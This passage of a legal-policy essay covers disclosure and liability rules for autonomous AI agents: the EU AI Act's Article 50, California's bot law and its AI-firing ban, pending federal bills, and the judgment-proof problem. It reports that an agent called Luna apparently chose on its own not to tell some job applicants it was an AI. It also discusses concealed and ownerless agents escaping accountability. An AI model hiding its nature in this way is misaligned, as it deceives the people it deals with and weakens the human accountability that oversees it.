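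Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, an AI agent working as a freelancer would normally have to disclose that it is an AI when it writes to a client in the EU. The rule may not apply if the agent only uploads files, because it may not interact directly with anyone. Similarly, a selling agent has to disclose itself if it answers customers' questions, but probably not if it only sets prices behind an ordinary checkout page. An AI that interviews job applicants should tell them it is an AI, and it will probably also count as a high-risk system, with further duties from December 2027.

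Article 50 requires the provider to design the agent so that it discloses it is an AI. If Sam buys such an agent and instructs it to pose as a man called Peter, the provider may still have complied. The EU's other rules on fraud and consumer protection might apply to Sam, especially if he used the false identity to sell something.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, applies to the person who uses the bot. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the message. The purpose must also be to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. A user who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

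The law covers a shop whose bots pose as satisfied customers. It might also cover an AI freelancer that pretends to be human to sell its services, but if the freelancer delivers exactly the logo it promised, the client would have trouble showing any deception about the content. Hiring an employee isn't obviously a purchase or sale. Even if the law covered hiring, a court would have to find a person who intended the deception, and Luna apparently decided on its own not to tell some job applicants that it was an AI.

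Two federal bills would add disclosure rules. The GUARD Act, mainly meant to protect children, would make chatbots disclose that they are not human, according to Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, and it reached the full Senate's calendar on 11 May. A chatbot that sells furniture might have to comply, but an agent that only emails clients might not count as a chatbot. The Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act would require disclosure when AI imitates a human in phone calls or text messages, according to a tracker by the law firm Steptoe, which listed it as introduced in early 2026. It could apply to Luna's calls to painters, but perhaps not to messages on a freelance platform.

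In September 2026, the month after Andon Labs announced Luna's first dismissal, California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. This rule, the state's newest, limits what an AI employer may do and doesn't address disclosure. Andon Labs' procedure would probably have satisfied such a ban, since people reviewed Luna's recommendation before they carried it out. But human review adds very little protection if the manager approves every recommendation.

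The ban on firing matters most for employers that use software as a manager. It doesn't affect a software seller with no staff. It may also not protect freelancers who lose a client or RentAHuman workers whose jobs an agent cancels, because they usually aren't employees. Since an AI can't be the legal employer, the duty falls on the company behind it.

### When nobody can pay

Liability has two purposes. It compensates victims, and it gives people a reason to prevent harm. Both depend on finding somebody who has money. A careful operator's calculation looks roughly like this:

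expected cost = chance of harm × chance that victims find the operator × (the damage or the operator's assets, whichever is smaller)

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of damage in a year, and a human reviewer who would prevent it costs $4,000. A large company that victims are certain to find expects to pay $10,000 in damages without the reviewer, so hiring one saves it money. A student with $5,000 in the bank expects to lose only $500 and has no financial reason to pay for a review. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Higher damages don't solve it, because the student can't pay more than $5,000.

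Concealment has a similar effect on people who do have money. If victims could trace the large company's agent only one time in four, the company's expected cost would fall to $2,500, and it would also save money by doing without the reviewer. A company can also limit the assets at risk by putting the agent into a separate LLC with little money. To make the owners pay, a victim has to spend money on a lawsuit that may recover nothing.

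An ownerless agent is the extreme case, because a court may be unable to seize even the money in its wallet. LoPucki's point about prison also applies to damages, which may not deter an agent because nothing guarantees that it is designed to protect its balance.

Lawmakers could instead hold a developer, a platform or a company that rents out computers liable. These are easier to find, usually have more money, and may be able to prevent the harm by building in safeguards or closing an account. But they would pass the cost on to honest users, and a developer has little control over a model once it has been downloaded. Compulsory insurance, or a deposit paid when an agent is registered, would secure money for victims before any harm occurs, but only for enrolled agents. Making workers strictly liable would be much less effective, because someone who collects parcels for $30 each is easy to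 find but probably couldn't repay the victims.

The table sets out whom each rule reaches, depending on who is behind the agent.

| Rule | Delegated agent | Concealed agent | Ownerless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent-agent doctrine (England) | The principal is guilty if they planned the crime | The same, if the police can identify the principal | No human planner; a worker who knew could still be guilty |
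| Negligence, with California's AB 316 | The principal or developer may have to pay | The same, once the victim finds them | Perhaps the developer or the person who started the agent |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (not yet law) | The operator and developer, for hacking only | The same | The developer, for hacking only |
| Providers' contracts | The business customer bears more of the cost | The same, if the agent runs under a customer's account | No effect if there is no customer |
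| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | The provider must build in disclosure | A breach by the provider if its design hides the AI from people it deals with | The provider, if there is one to fine |
| California's bot law | Clear disclosure avoids liability | The user, if they meant to deceive someone for a sale or a vote | Nobody is using the bot |
| California's ban on firing by AI alone | The employer needs a human decision | The same, even if staff don't know that their manager is an AI | No effect without a legal employer |
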